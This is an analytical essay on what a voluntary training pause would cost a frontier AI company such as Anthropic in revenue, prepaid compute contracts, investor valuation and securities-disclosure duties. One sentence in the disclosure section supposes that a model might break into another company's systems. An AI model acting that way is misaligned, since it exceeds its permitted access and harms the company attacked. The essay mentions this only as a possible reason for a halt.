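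Price cuts explain only part of the slower growth. Anthropic estimated that lower prices and contract discounts cost it about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back would raise revenue growth from 47% to 52%. Holidays may have mattered more. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that AI spending per employee among the top 1% of businesses fell 9.7% in August, when many engineers are away. Nobody has separated the effect of the holidays from that of weaker models.

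Spending had still not picked up much by October, when spending on tokens by the businesses in Ramp's data grew 0.5% for Anthropic and 2.1% for OpenAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026). The share of businesses paying Anthropic nevertheless kept rising, from 43.5% in July to 44.8% in October. Because businesses can hold back spending while keeping their accounts, a paused company that watches its customer count will notice trouble late. It should watch usage by its largest customers instead.

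A voluntary pause would affect customers in the same way, by making the company's models look weaker each month compared with the alternatives. But Anthropic released models throughout the quarter. By late August, about a month after its launch, Opus 5 had overtaken Fable in business spending. A paused company would have had no Opus 5, so it should expect a worse result than Anthropic's. How much worse depends largely on how often its rivals release something new.

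### How soon a frozen model is overtaken

OpenAI released new families of frontier models in April, July and early September of 2026. If Anthropic had stopped all development on June 9, the day it released Fable, it would have had a few weeks before it met serious competition on price and less than three months before it faced a new generation of models. Ramp called Fable the best AI model ever to reach the market, but within about a month GPT-5.6 Sol offered businesses somewhat lower performance at half the price. In July, Fable earned only about three quarters as much as Sol. GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3, 86 days after Fable's launch. A company that paused while level with its rivals would have less time than Anthropic.

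A company whose models are overtaken on quality does not lose all its customers at once, because customers respond to improvements unevenly. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes a study of this by two OpenAI researchers, Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar. Between April 20 and November 22, the average business user's weekly requests to OpenAI's frontier models grew to 3.5 times their earlier level, while requests to all its models grew to 1.4 times, so businesses were moving their work to the newest models.

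The researchers then compared, for 19 kinds of department such as engineering and sales, how much GPT-5.6 had improved on a test of the department's professional tasks and how much faster the department's use of frontier models grew. The correlation was 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Improvement on the test accounts for only about 12% of the differences in growth between departments. The rest must come from things the test doesn't capture, which probably include price and habit.

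This is mildly good news for a company that pauses, but its revenue depends heavily on engineers, who can easily switch to a rival. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Engineers use frontier models more than most other staff and can test a rival's new model on their own code the day it comes out.

### Estimating the loss

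A simple formula turns these observations into money. If a company loses the same fraction of its revenue every month, then

revenue after t months = R0 × (1 − d)^t

where R0 is monthly revenue when the losses begin and d is the fraction lost each month. Anthropic's average in the third quarter, $5.65 billion a month, is a reasonable starting point. No one knows the right value of d for a paused company, so the three in the table are assumptions, chosen to cover a wide range.

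| Assumed d | A situation that would produce it | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Time until revenue halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Rivals win customers slightly faster than the whole market grows | $5.3 billion | $5.0 billion | $4.4 billion | 34 months |
| 8% | Usage stays level while prices fall as they did from March to September 2026 | $4.4 billion | $3.4 billion | $2.1 billion | 8 months |
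| 20% | Usage stays level while prices fall as they did in October 2026, or large customers leave quickly | $2.9 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.4 billion | 3 months |

The two higher values come from Ramp's price data. The average price of a million tokens fell 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to $0.68, or roughly 8% a month. It then fell 21% in a single month in the autumn. Some of this decline came from customers choosing cheaper models, so the price of any one model probably fell more slowly. But the 8% and 20% cases also assume that a paused company keeps all its usage, which is optimistic if its models are ageing. The middle row seems the most useful for planning a pause of six months or more, and the bottom row is a sensible stress test.

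If revenue fell by 2% a month, the company would lose about $2.3 billion over the first six months. At 8% a month it would lose about $8.3 billion, and at 20% about $17.2 billion. It would also miss out on about $5.1 billion if its revenue would otherwise have grown by 4% a month, roughly Anthropic's pace in August and September. At 14% a month, the pace implied by the rise from the second quarter to the third, it would miss out on about $21 billion. In the mildest case, the missed growth is more than twice the lost revenue, so most of the damage would not appear in the accounts as a fall in revenue.

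Real losses should start late, because customers have little reason to move until a rival catches up. With a lead of three months and a loss of 8% a month after that, revenue six months into the pause would be $4.4 billion a month, compared with $3.4 billion if the losses began immediately. Losses could also come in jumps. Anthropic's five largest customers provided 21% of its revenue in the third quarter, or about 4% each on average, so losing one could reduce revenue as much as two months of decline at the lowest rate.

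The formula also leaves out recovery. Customers who can leave without notice can return just as easily, and OpenAI benefited from this in July, when GPT-5.6 revived its sales after a sluggish first half of the year. A company that ends its pause with a strong model could win back usage within weeks, but having one ready to release would be difficult after months without training.

### What a paused company can do about it

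A pausing company's main asset is its existing models. Customers are less attached to the newest model than the companies' marketing suggests. Ramp's estimates of July spending on each Claude model put Opus 4.8, by then an older model, at 28% and Fable at 8% (Willison, 2026). In Hammond's article, Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, which has invested close to $1 billion in Anthropic, said that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier".

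Some markets suit an ageing model well. Between June and October, customer service and support grew from 0.8% to 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could classify, and Kharazian expects this work to rely on cheaper, faster models. A paused company could direct its sales staff there. But it would face the fiercest price competition there, and the top of the market still brings in most of the money. Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra together took 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than in September.

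Cutting prices is the quickest response to a rival's better model, but also the easiest for the rival to copy. OpenAI's finance chief said in September that the company had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80% since launch (Fortune, 2026). By October, Anthropic had cut prices by 90% with its new Haiku 5.5 to match Luna, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. After an 80% cut, a company must sell five times as many tokens to earn the same revenue, and after a 90% cut, ten times as many. A paused company could serve some of that extra demand with chips its researchers had stopped using. It would do better with modest cuts on models that customers already like than with a price war.

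Contracts with a minimum spend offer firmer protection. Anthropic has been moving large customers into multi-year agreements that they cannot cancel, in which they commit to a fixed minimum spend in exchange for a lower price per token. A company with enough of these contracts could still collect much of its revenue if its models fell behind. Anthropic is far from having enough. At the third quarter's pace, it would bring in about $34 billion in six months, and its remaining performance obligations in June would cover only about a third of that, even if all of them fell due within the six months.

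Customers also have good reasons to refuse long-term contracts. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advised them to resist such contracts. Michael Levine, finance chief of the technology company Fireblocks, said in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet in a field where "someone can jump over everybody else". A customer who suspects that a pause is coming will ask for a larger discount or the right to leave if the model falls behind, and that right would defeat the purpose of the contract. So these contracts have to be signed well before anyone is thinking about a pause. A company that sells them while secretly planning a pause would also be mistreating its customers, who would probably remember it.

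Restricted access lets a company earn some revenue from a model it considers too dangerous to sell widely. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and the government accepted a similar arrangement when it let selected organizations back onto Mythos 5 before everyone else. The approach could protect a good deal of revenue if the vetted customers are also the big spenders. Anthropic has only about 250 customers that each bring in more than $10 million a year, few enough to vet individually. Restricted access works only for a company that has finished a new model and is holding back its release. A company that has stopped training has no new model to offer, and one that fears what its model might do even when used carefully shouldn't offer it to anyone.

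A company that pauses by choice can easily tell customers beforehand which models will stay on sale, for how long and at what price. A business that has built a product on one of those models may prefer a written promise that the model will remain available for a year to a slightly better one elsewhere. Anthropic had no time to give such notice in June, when it received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. and cut off its customers that night. But if a company gives advance notice, rivals will also learn exactly when to approach its customers, and the customers can start testing alternatives before the pause begins. OpenAI avoided this by announcing its halt in training afterwards, but a company can't keep a six-month pause quiet for long. It would do best to tell its largest customers shortly before the public, with the guarantees already in writing.

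Finally, a company can try to use its caution as a selling point. Kharazian told TechCrunch in June that the dispute over Fable would probably help Anthropic, because there is "a lot of aura" in having a model named as too dangerous to use (AIChief republished the interview). He pointed out that Anthropic's best month for winning business customers was the one in which the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk. The timing is suggestive, but Anthropic was also selling very good models then, so the label's effect is hard to separate from that of the models' quality.

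The aura can also hurt a company. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that Anthropic had invited the June order by describing its product in its own publicity as a weapon. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that such government actions could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The complaints after Fable's return suggest that customers like the idea of a dangerously capable model much more than the safeguards that come with it. Only a company that has the most powerful model and is holding it back has this appeal. A company whose models have fallen behind must persuade customers to value reliability and security for their own sake, and the 2026 sales figures give little sign that many would pay extra for them.

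## Paying for computing power ordered in advance

When a company's sales fall, it would normally cut its largest expense. Anthropic's is computing power, which cost about 58 cents for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic ordered most of its capacity well in advance, and a pause does not cancel those orders.

### How the contracts work

In a typical cloud contract, the supplier reserves part of its data centers for several years and the customer promises a minimum payment. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists three such minimums: $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by mid-2033. Anthropic owes this money "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference.

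*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can leave these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. These terms protect Anthropic if a supplier is late, but they probably don't let it refuse capacity delivered on time.

The agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are much easier to end. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under them into 2029, and expects all the capacity to arrive by December 2026, when the bill will reach about $3.1 billion a month. The initial fixed periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would stop paying between April and June 2027 and save about $37 billion a year.

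Anthropic also leases chips directly and puts them in data centers that partners build and run for it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Commitments for the buildings and their power supply last longer than those for the chips. Some of these agreements run for 20 years, require payment for computing whether or not Anthropic takes it, and pass on fuel costs without a cap, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

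### How much Anthropic owes, and when

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $475 billion to more than $900 billion. They differ because reporters counted different things and Anthropic kept signing contracts. The newest figure comes from an amendment to the S-1 filed on November 10, which EconoTimes covered in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

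| Total | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases only, with the SpaceXAI deals at their maximum |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of computing agreements, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for TPUs (AI chips designed by Google) arriving from 2028 to 2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven infrastructure agreements, 70% of their value non-cancellable |
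| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | The $475 billion plus chip leases; the sum matches $125 billion of rent and the top TPU estimate |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | A rounded total from the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Purchases and leases in the November 2 amendment |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, as amended on November 10 |

The last figure is the best measure of what Anthropic has signed for, although some of it could be avoided. Anthropic left the TPU estimate out of its table of obligations, and including it would bring the total above $1 trillion. The separate categories in the October filing overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Global Data Center Hub lists $265.6 billion of minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by the end of June, then about $245 billion of obligations added later. At the end of 2025, the first two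 categories came to only about $105 billion.

Anthropic gives payment dates by broad period, not by year. It expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, but EconoTimes does not make clear whether this includes the $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months. The ranges below cover both possibilities, and the yearly averages are calculated from them.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
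|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381–452 billion | $117–139 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $379–449 billion | $25–30 billion |

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $39 billion a year at that rate. The $70.7 billion due in the first year is 1.8 times that, so Anthropic's computing bill will grow steeply even if it signs no more contracts. If it paused training in early 2027, new chips would keep arriving even though chips it already had were idle.

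Anthropic's payments are heavier from late 2027 to 2030. At its third-quarter pace, it earns about $68 billion a year, roughly half of what it must pay in each of those years. It told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, but that it expects growth to slow. Growth lost to a pause would therefore hurt most a year or two afterward.

In December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay for computing power if demand is lower than expected. That plan was reassuring when the company had signed for about $105 billion, but it is less so now, and a long pause could push growth below that scenario.

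### Cash and credit lines

Anthropic has more than enough money for the first year's payments. Sean found that at the end of September it had $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion in undrawn credit. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that its stock market listing had raised about $91.6 billion and a private share sale, partly to its own suppliers, another $26.0 billion. Without subtracting fees or spending since September, cash and investments total about $250 billion, or three and a half times the payments due in the first year.

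Some of Anthropic's other financing would be hard to use during a pause. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by December 2030, but it can defer money tied to revenue targets. Zinner notes that this sum shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google uses its option to buy shares alongside the listing, and Google was among the buyers in November. Amazon offers up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps, each available once Anthropic reaches a computing capacity milestone. Postponing deliveries from Amazon to save money during a pause could also delay access to these funds.

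Broadcom's $42 billion credit line gives Anthropic more time to pay chip rent during a pause, but no cash for other bills. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic gives Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued in what the contract calls a Breach Period, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. A billion dollars of rent paid this way becomes about $1.09 billion after a year, or $1.14 billion at the higher rate.

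### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI would probably find it harder than Anthropic to pay for its computing orders during a pause. Its draft prospectus is confidential, so outsiders can't compare its contracts with Anthropic's in detail. But the journalist Ed Zitron published OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, they show $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, with close to half of the costs paid to Microsoft.

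OpenAI's expected spending on computing in 2026 averages $12.5 billion a quarter, more than its third-quarter revenue. It raised only slightly more in March than Anthropic received from its share sales in November. A long pause would therefore use up OpenAI's cash sooner than Anthropic's, unless OpenAI's contracts are much easier to leave.

Google DeepMind is in a different position because its parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising and owns a cloud business. If DeepMind stopped training, Google could rent the freed chips to cloud customers without asking a supplier's permission. Anthropic's minimum payments alone bring Google an average of $16.5 billion a year, and Anthropic would owe them even if it paused too. Google still needs outside money for its expansion, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions its plan to raise $80 billion. Google's managers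 would have to explain a pause to investors, but the company wouldn't need AI revenue to stay solvent.

### What a training pause frees

AI companies use computing power both to serve customers and to do research, and a training pause frees only chips used for research. How Anthropic's computing power is split between the two is uncertain. Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research in the first half of 2026 can't all be computing, because the company's entire bill for compute and infrastructure was $8.9 billion. The research figure probably includes other costs, such as pay.

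Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the same period. If all of that was computing, about $6.5 billion, or nearly three quarters of the computing bill, went to other uses, mostly research. At the same split, other uses would cost about $2.4 billion a month in the third quarter. A training pause could free at most this much, because research computing also includes safety experiments and the models that Anthropic's staff use every day.

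### Using the freed chips

Anthropic could save money most quickly by replacing expensive rentals. In the third quarter, it paid $5.0 billion for computing under short-term commitments. Rijo quotes the company as saying that this computing costs "significantly more" than its long-term capacity. During a pause, Anthropic could move customers onto research chips that it must pay for anyway and let the short-term rentals lapse. It has built software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different cloud providers, which should make the move easier. This would save at most $5.0 billion a quarter, about 70% of the cost of the research chips.

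Much of this short-term computing may come from SpaceXAI, though Anthropic hasn't given a breakdown. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's S-1, which put the price of the deals signed in May at $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter. If much of the computing does come from SpaceXAI, most of the saving could not begin until spring 2027.

Giving this capacity back could also undermine the pause. SpaceX trains its Grok models in one of the data centers Anthropic uses. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) describes SpaceX's AI division as a direct competitor and says the original deal covered more than 220,000 GPUs. If Anthropic left this contract, the cheapest one to leave, a rival could quickly use the chips to train a stronger model. SpaceX can also use the 90-day exit, so it could take the capacity back while Anthropic still needed it for customers.

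Using the freed chips to serve more customers would bring in money instead of saving it. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models exceeds its computing power, so the extra chips could let it relax usage limits. But if serving customers takes only about a quarter of its computing power, usage would have to grow almost fourfold to fill it. Business spending on Anthropic's tokens was nearly flat in October, and a paused company would be selling an ageing model. Customers might use some of the freed computing power in the first months but are very unlikely to use all of it.

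Safety research is the use of the chips that best fits the reason for pausing. The experiments earn nothing, but they cost little extra because the company must pay for the chips anyway. The company will probably run out of people who can design and interpret experiments long before it runs out of chips. Some of the most useful experiments involve training a model, so the company has to decide in advance which training runs the pause allows.

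Subletting could even be profitable in the market of late 2026, if short-term capacity rents for much more than a company pays under its long contracts. SpaceX already lets Anthropic use data centers that SpaceX also needs for its own models. A paused company would probably need its supplier's consent to sublet, and the supplier might prefer to sell its own spare capacity. A sudden release of so many chips would also push prices down. The most eager tenants would be other AI developers, so a company that paused for safety reasons should rent to drug companies or universities instead, even at a lower price.

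Deferring new capacity helps only in a long pause, because Anthropic orders computing power 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Cancelling future orders saves nothing during a six-month halt. Anthropic has more control over the data centers it leases directly, since it secures the building first and commits to most of the chips later, but it may still owe rent and power costs on a building without chips. Microsoft has told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others is behind schedule. If this affects Anthropic's share, Anthropic may be able to cancel the late blocks of capacity.

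Anthropic can also ask its suppliers for easier terms. They have a reason to agree, because they own shares in Anthropic and would lose money if it failed. However, Google, Amazon and Microsoft also build their own AI products. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete. To renegotiate, Anthropic would have to tell them how much capacity it no longer needs and for how long. A supplier that is short of chips might agree to release Anthropic from part of its contract and use the chips to train its own models, which would save Anthropic money but shrink its lead faster.

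### Terms to agree before a pause

A company could avoid much of this bargaining by including terms for a safety halt when it signs its contracts. The most useful term would be a right to postpone deliveries and payments for, say, six months, with the contract extended by the same period. The supplier would still receive all its money, but later.

The interest on postponed payments is a rough price for this right. Sean estimates that Anthropic's minimum payments to the three cloud providers average about $34 billion a year, or $17 billion over six months. Postponing those payments by six months would cost about $770 million at the 9% interest Broadcom charges, or about four days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A supplier would charge more if its chips sat idle during the delay, and less if it could rent them to someone else.

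A right to resell capacity would help too, particularly if the contract barred resale to other frontier developers. The company could also ask for any shortfall payments it makes during a pause to count as credit towards computing it uses afterwards.

Suppliers have a serious objection to all these terms. Data center developers borrow on the strength of the tenant's promise to pay, and lenders will value that promise less if the tenant can suspend payment. A company that had ordered too much could also claim a safety problem to escape its bills. To address these concerns, the contract could let the company suspend payment only once and only for a fixed share of capacity, and require an outside evaluator to confirm the danger. Waiting for the evaluator would delay the suspension, but suppliers would have little reason to accept a right that the company could invoke on its own word.

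No public contract is known to contain such a term. Rijo went through the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its S-1 and found large parts of the commercial agreements blacked out. The blacked-out parts are unlikely to include a safety clause, because companies may only withhold details that are not material to investors, and a right to suspend billions in payments would surely be material. The exhibits he lists do not include the main cloud purchase contracts, which Anthropic only summarizes in the prospectus. That summary mentions "certain adjustments and exceptions" to the Google and Amazon minimums, one of which could conceivably cover a safety halt.

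Suppliers have little reason to renegotiate contracts that already guarantee them payment, so Anthropic's best chance of negotiating terms that allow for a pause is in deals it hasn't yet signed or finished. The TPU purchases for 2028 to 2031 are a promising place to start, because the amount due still depends on prices, delivery and how the chips are deployed.

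## Keeping investors and lenders

A paused company must keep paying for most of the computing power it ordered, so it needs either a large cash reserve or investors and lenders willing to provide more. Anthropic's investors gave it such a reserve in November 2026, but they paid a price based on years of expected fast growth, which a pause would delay.

### What investors can do, and how soon

Private backers can decline the next funding round. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, lists Anthropic rounds in September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, so a private company growing this fast has to go back to its investors every three to five months. A refusal would have done Anthropic little harm even before it went public. By Mowshowitz's count in October, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. OpenAI is far more vulnerable. Peterson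 cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI projected a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. The $122 billion that investors committed in March would cover a little over two years of that.

Investors who pay in stages, as Google does with Anthropic, can act sooner by holding back the next instalment.

Public shareholders can sell within minutes. This takes no cash from the company, since another investor buys the shares, but it can lower the share price and make later fundraising more expensive. To raise $50 billion at its listing price of $83 a share, Anthropic would have to issue about 600 million shares. At $50 a share it would need to issue a billion, leaving existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Shareholders can also pressure the directors, but they can't vote down a pause, because Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes and an independent trust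 elects most of the board.

Lawsuits are slower and usually take years. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements or, with more difficulty, over how directors balanced profit against safety. Enforcing the trust's terms is harder still. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) found that outside shareholders who want to do so must together hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and keep that stake until the case ends. At Anthropic's size, such a stake would cost tens of billions of dollars.

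Lenders respond to missed payments and broken loan terms, and a pause by itself is neither. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that failing to meet some obligations could trigger other defaults, bring forward debt repayments and threaten its access to computing power. Anthropic has enough cash to make such a failure unlikely in the first year of a pause. It can rely less on its $14.8 billion of undrawn credit, because loan agreements often let a lender refuse new money after a "material adverse change" in the borrower's business. A company should check its agreements for such a clause before it announces a pause.

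### Why a pause strikes at the valuation

Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion was about 20 times its run-rate revenue. Nobody pays that much for current sales. Peterson worked backwards from the price to find the growth that would justify it, using a standard method:

value = sum over ten years of (revenue × cash margin) / (1 + r)^t + value of everything after year ten

Here t is the number of years from now, the cash margin is the share of revenue left after all costs and investment, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors demand. In his main case, r is 15%, the margin rises steadily from −10% to 25%, and revenue grows by 2% a year after the tenth year. Anthropic would then need revenue of $1.47 trillion in year ten, or growth of about 41% a year. With a discount rate of 10% and a final margin of 40%, it would need $386 billion, or 23% growth a year. Peterson doesn't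 know what investors assumed, and he warns that a headline valuation can overstate what a company is worth. But even his easier case requires Anthropic's revenue to grow about eightfold.

He finds that about 74% of the value comes from cash that arrives after year ten, and that doubling the starting revenue reduces the revenue needed in year ten by only 2–3%. A few months of weak sales during a pause therefore matter little to the valuation unless they change what investors expect in the 2030s.

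Peterson's main case can be used to estimate the cost of a six-month halt in Anthropic's growth, after which growth resumes at the old rate. If all later cash arrives six months late, discounting at 15% a year lowers the company's value today by 6.7%. If the AI boom ends on the same date regardless, the company permanently loses half a year of growth at 41% a year, and its value falls by 15.8%. The second assumption better suits a pause by Anthropic alone, because rivals would take customers during it.

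| What buyers expect | Growth comes late | Growth is lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| One three-month pause | −3.4% ($33 billion) | −8.2% ($80 billion) |
| One six-month pause | −6.7% ($65 billion) | −15.8% ($153 billion) |
| Three six-month pauses within five years | −18.9% ($183 billion) | −40.3% ($389 billion) |

If buyers conclude from one six-month pause that two more will follow, the company loses another $118 billion to $237 billion of value, which is more than it lost from the pause itself. Both drops in value are much larger than the $8.3 billion of revenue that six months of 8% monthly losses would cost.

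Investors' sense of risk matters as much as the delay. If a pause led them to demand a return of 16% instead of 15%, the company's value would fall by about 13% even without any delay. If the pause persuaded them that the company was safer and they accepted 14%, its value would rise by about 15%, enough to cancel the loss from a six-month delay.

Investors might have reason to accept some loss from a pause. Nolan cites Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, in which case shareholders would bear much of the loss. A shareholder who cares only about money should accept a pause that costs 6.7% of the company's value if it removes a risk of more than about 7% that an accident will destroy the company. But although all investors can see a delay, few could estimate the risk of such an accident with any confidence.

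### How markets reacted in 2026

Amodei's call for the AI industry to slow down was the clearest test of how investors would react to a slowdown. He published it on Saturday, September 12, and Musk and Altman supported him. On Monday, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% in Tokyo, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report that cites CNBC. The memory-chip maker SK Hynix fell more than 6%, and ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, fell more than 4%. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet also slipped before the US market opened.

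Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that, at the time of writing, Nvidia was down more than 3% that day, while Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were up. She thought investors were separating companies that depend on endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. A pause by one company would affect prices differently, because chipmakers would keep their other customers and the paused company would save little on its fixed computing contracts. Fear of AI itself may also explain part of Nvidia's fall, since the news that week included a researcher's resignation and public warnings of human extinction.

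OpenAI's short pause in August did not visibly deter private investors. In October, Peterson cited Bloomberg reports that the company was negotiating to raise $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.43 trillion, 68% above its valuation in March. The talks were unfinished, however, and by then OpenAI had released Astra and ended its main halt in training.

Anthropic went public two months after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. On November 18 it priced its shares at $83, above a planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the initial sale at a record $81.3 billion. Amodei's request evidently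 did not put these buyers off, though they may have doubted that Anthropic would slow down alone.

Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the listing price on their first day, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell by more than 10% on the second day (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). By November 24 they were below $83, and Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, suggested that an Nvidia-backed rival and an analyst's warning were making buyers hesitate.

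On November 30, Amodei disclosed a delay in training. The shares closed at about $82.80 on December 3 and jumped 11% to $91.88 the next day, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). The disclosure evidently did not cause a lasting collapse, but its effect is impossible to isolate because so many other things could have moved the price. The second-day fall alone was larger than the 6.7% loss from a six-month delay in the milder case above.

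Some investors may already pay less for Anthropic's shares because of the company's structure. Axios predicted in June that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some to discount the stock, and Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, linked the stock's weak first week partly to governance. Any discount was too small to keep the shares from selling above the planned range.

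### What Anthropic told investors about safety and revenue

Anthropic warned investors that safety could cost them money. According to Sharma, the company explains in its S-1 that it assesses each new model and may then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. Anthropic also sets out its duties as a public benefit corporation on the opening pages. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes another passage, in which the company admits that its safeguards "are incomplete".

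Other parts of the S-1 point the other way. Mills notes that Anthropic ties its success to having the best frontier models and concedes that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down how much it would give up for safety. The consequences Sharma lists also concern releases, so an investor could reasonably have expected a late product without expecting Anthropic to leave its research chips idle for six months.

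This limits the legal protection the warning provides. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought shares in a public offering can sue the company over a serious misstatement or omission in its registration statement, even if nobody meant to deceive them. A specific warning makes such a suit much harder to win, because the buyers knew of the danger. However, the statutory protection for forecasts does not apply to initial public offerings, so Anthropic would have to rely on courts' general reluctance to hold companies liable for predictions that came with clear warnings.

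A warning also doesn't protect a company if the danger it describes has already arrived. In a case against Facebook, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled in 2023 that investors could sue over a statement that described the misuse of user data as possible when it had already happened. If Anthropic's managers had been planning a halt in November while telling buyers only that they "may" delay models, the warning would have given them little protection, because it covers a decision that the company made honestly after the sale. The State of AI argues that the company's warnings of catastrophe were easy publicity for years but carry legal liability in a prospectus.

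Good disclosure does not show that the pause was reasonable. It also does not protect the company if shareholders sue after an accident, claiming that directors knew of the danger and should have paused.

### When a listed company must disclose a halt

US law does not require a listed company to announce everything important as soon as it happens. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that silence is not misleading without a duty to speak, and in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence does not break the main anti-fraud rule. Half-truths do break it, and shareholders would have a strong case if an executive told analysts that the next model was on schedule while its training was on hold.

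A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, courts weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. A two-week halt in some training, like OpenAI's, might not meet this test on cost alone. An open-ended hold on the largest training run probably would, since the next product depends on it. Even if a halt isn't material, the reason for it can be, for example if a model has broken into another company's systems.

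Several rules create a duty to speak.

- Listed companies must report certain events to the securities regulator within four business days. A halt in training is not on the list, but ending a major contract is, and so is a default that brings forward a large debt. If Anthropic paused and gave up its SpaceXAI capacity, it would almost certainly have to report that.
- Periodic reports must describe known trends that are likely to affect revenue or cash, so a long pause would have to appear in the next one.
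- Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, requires prompt disclosure of material news. A company may wait if it can keep the news secret and early disclosure would harm a legitimate purpose, such as closing a security hole before attackers learn of it.

The law also restricts whom the company may tell first. Under Regulation FD, it cannot give material news to selected shareholders or analysts before the public unless they agree to keep it confidential. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so Anthropic would need them to agree to confidentiality before asking them to ease its computing contracts. The rule generally doesn't cover customers who hold no shares, but they could leak the news or trade on it, so a company should warn them only hours before it tells the public. Until the announcement, staff who know of the pause must not trade, and the company should not sell new shares.

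Because OpenAI was a private company, it could disclose its August halt after the fact. A listed company could do the same for a short, narrow halt, but not for a six-month pause.

### Amazon as shareholder, supplier and competitor

A strategic investor buys shares partly for the business the investment brings. Peterson points out that some backers sell computing power to the companies they fund, so they profit from those sales as well as from the shares. Large cloud companies had already promised about $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May.

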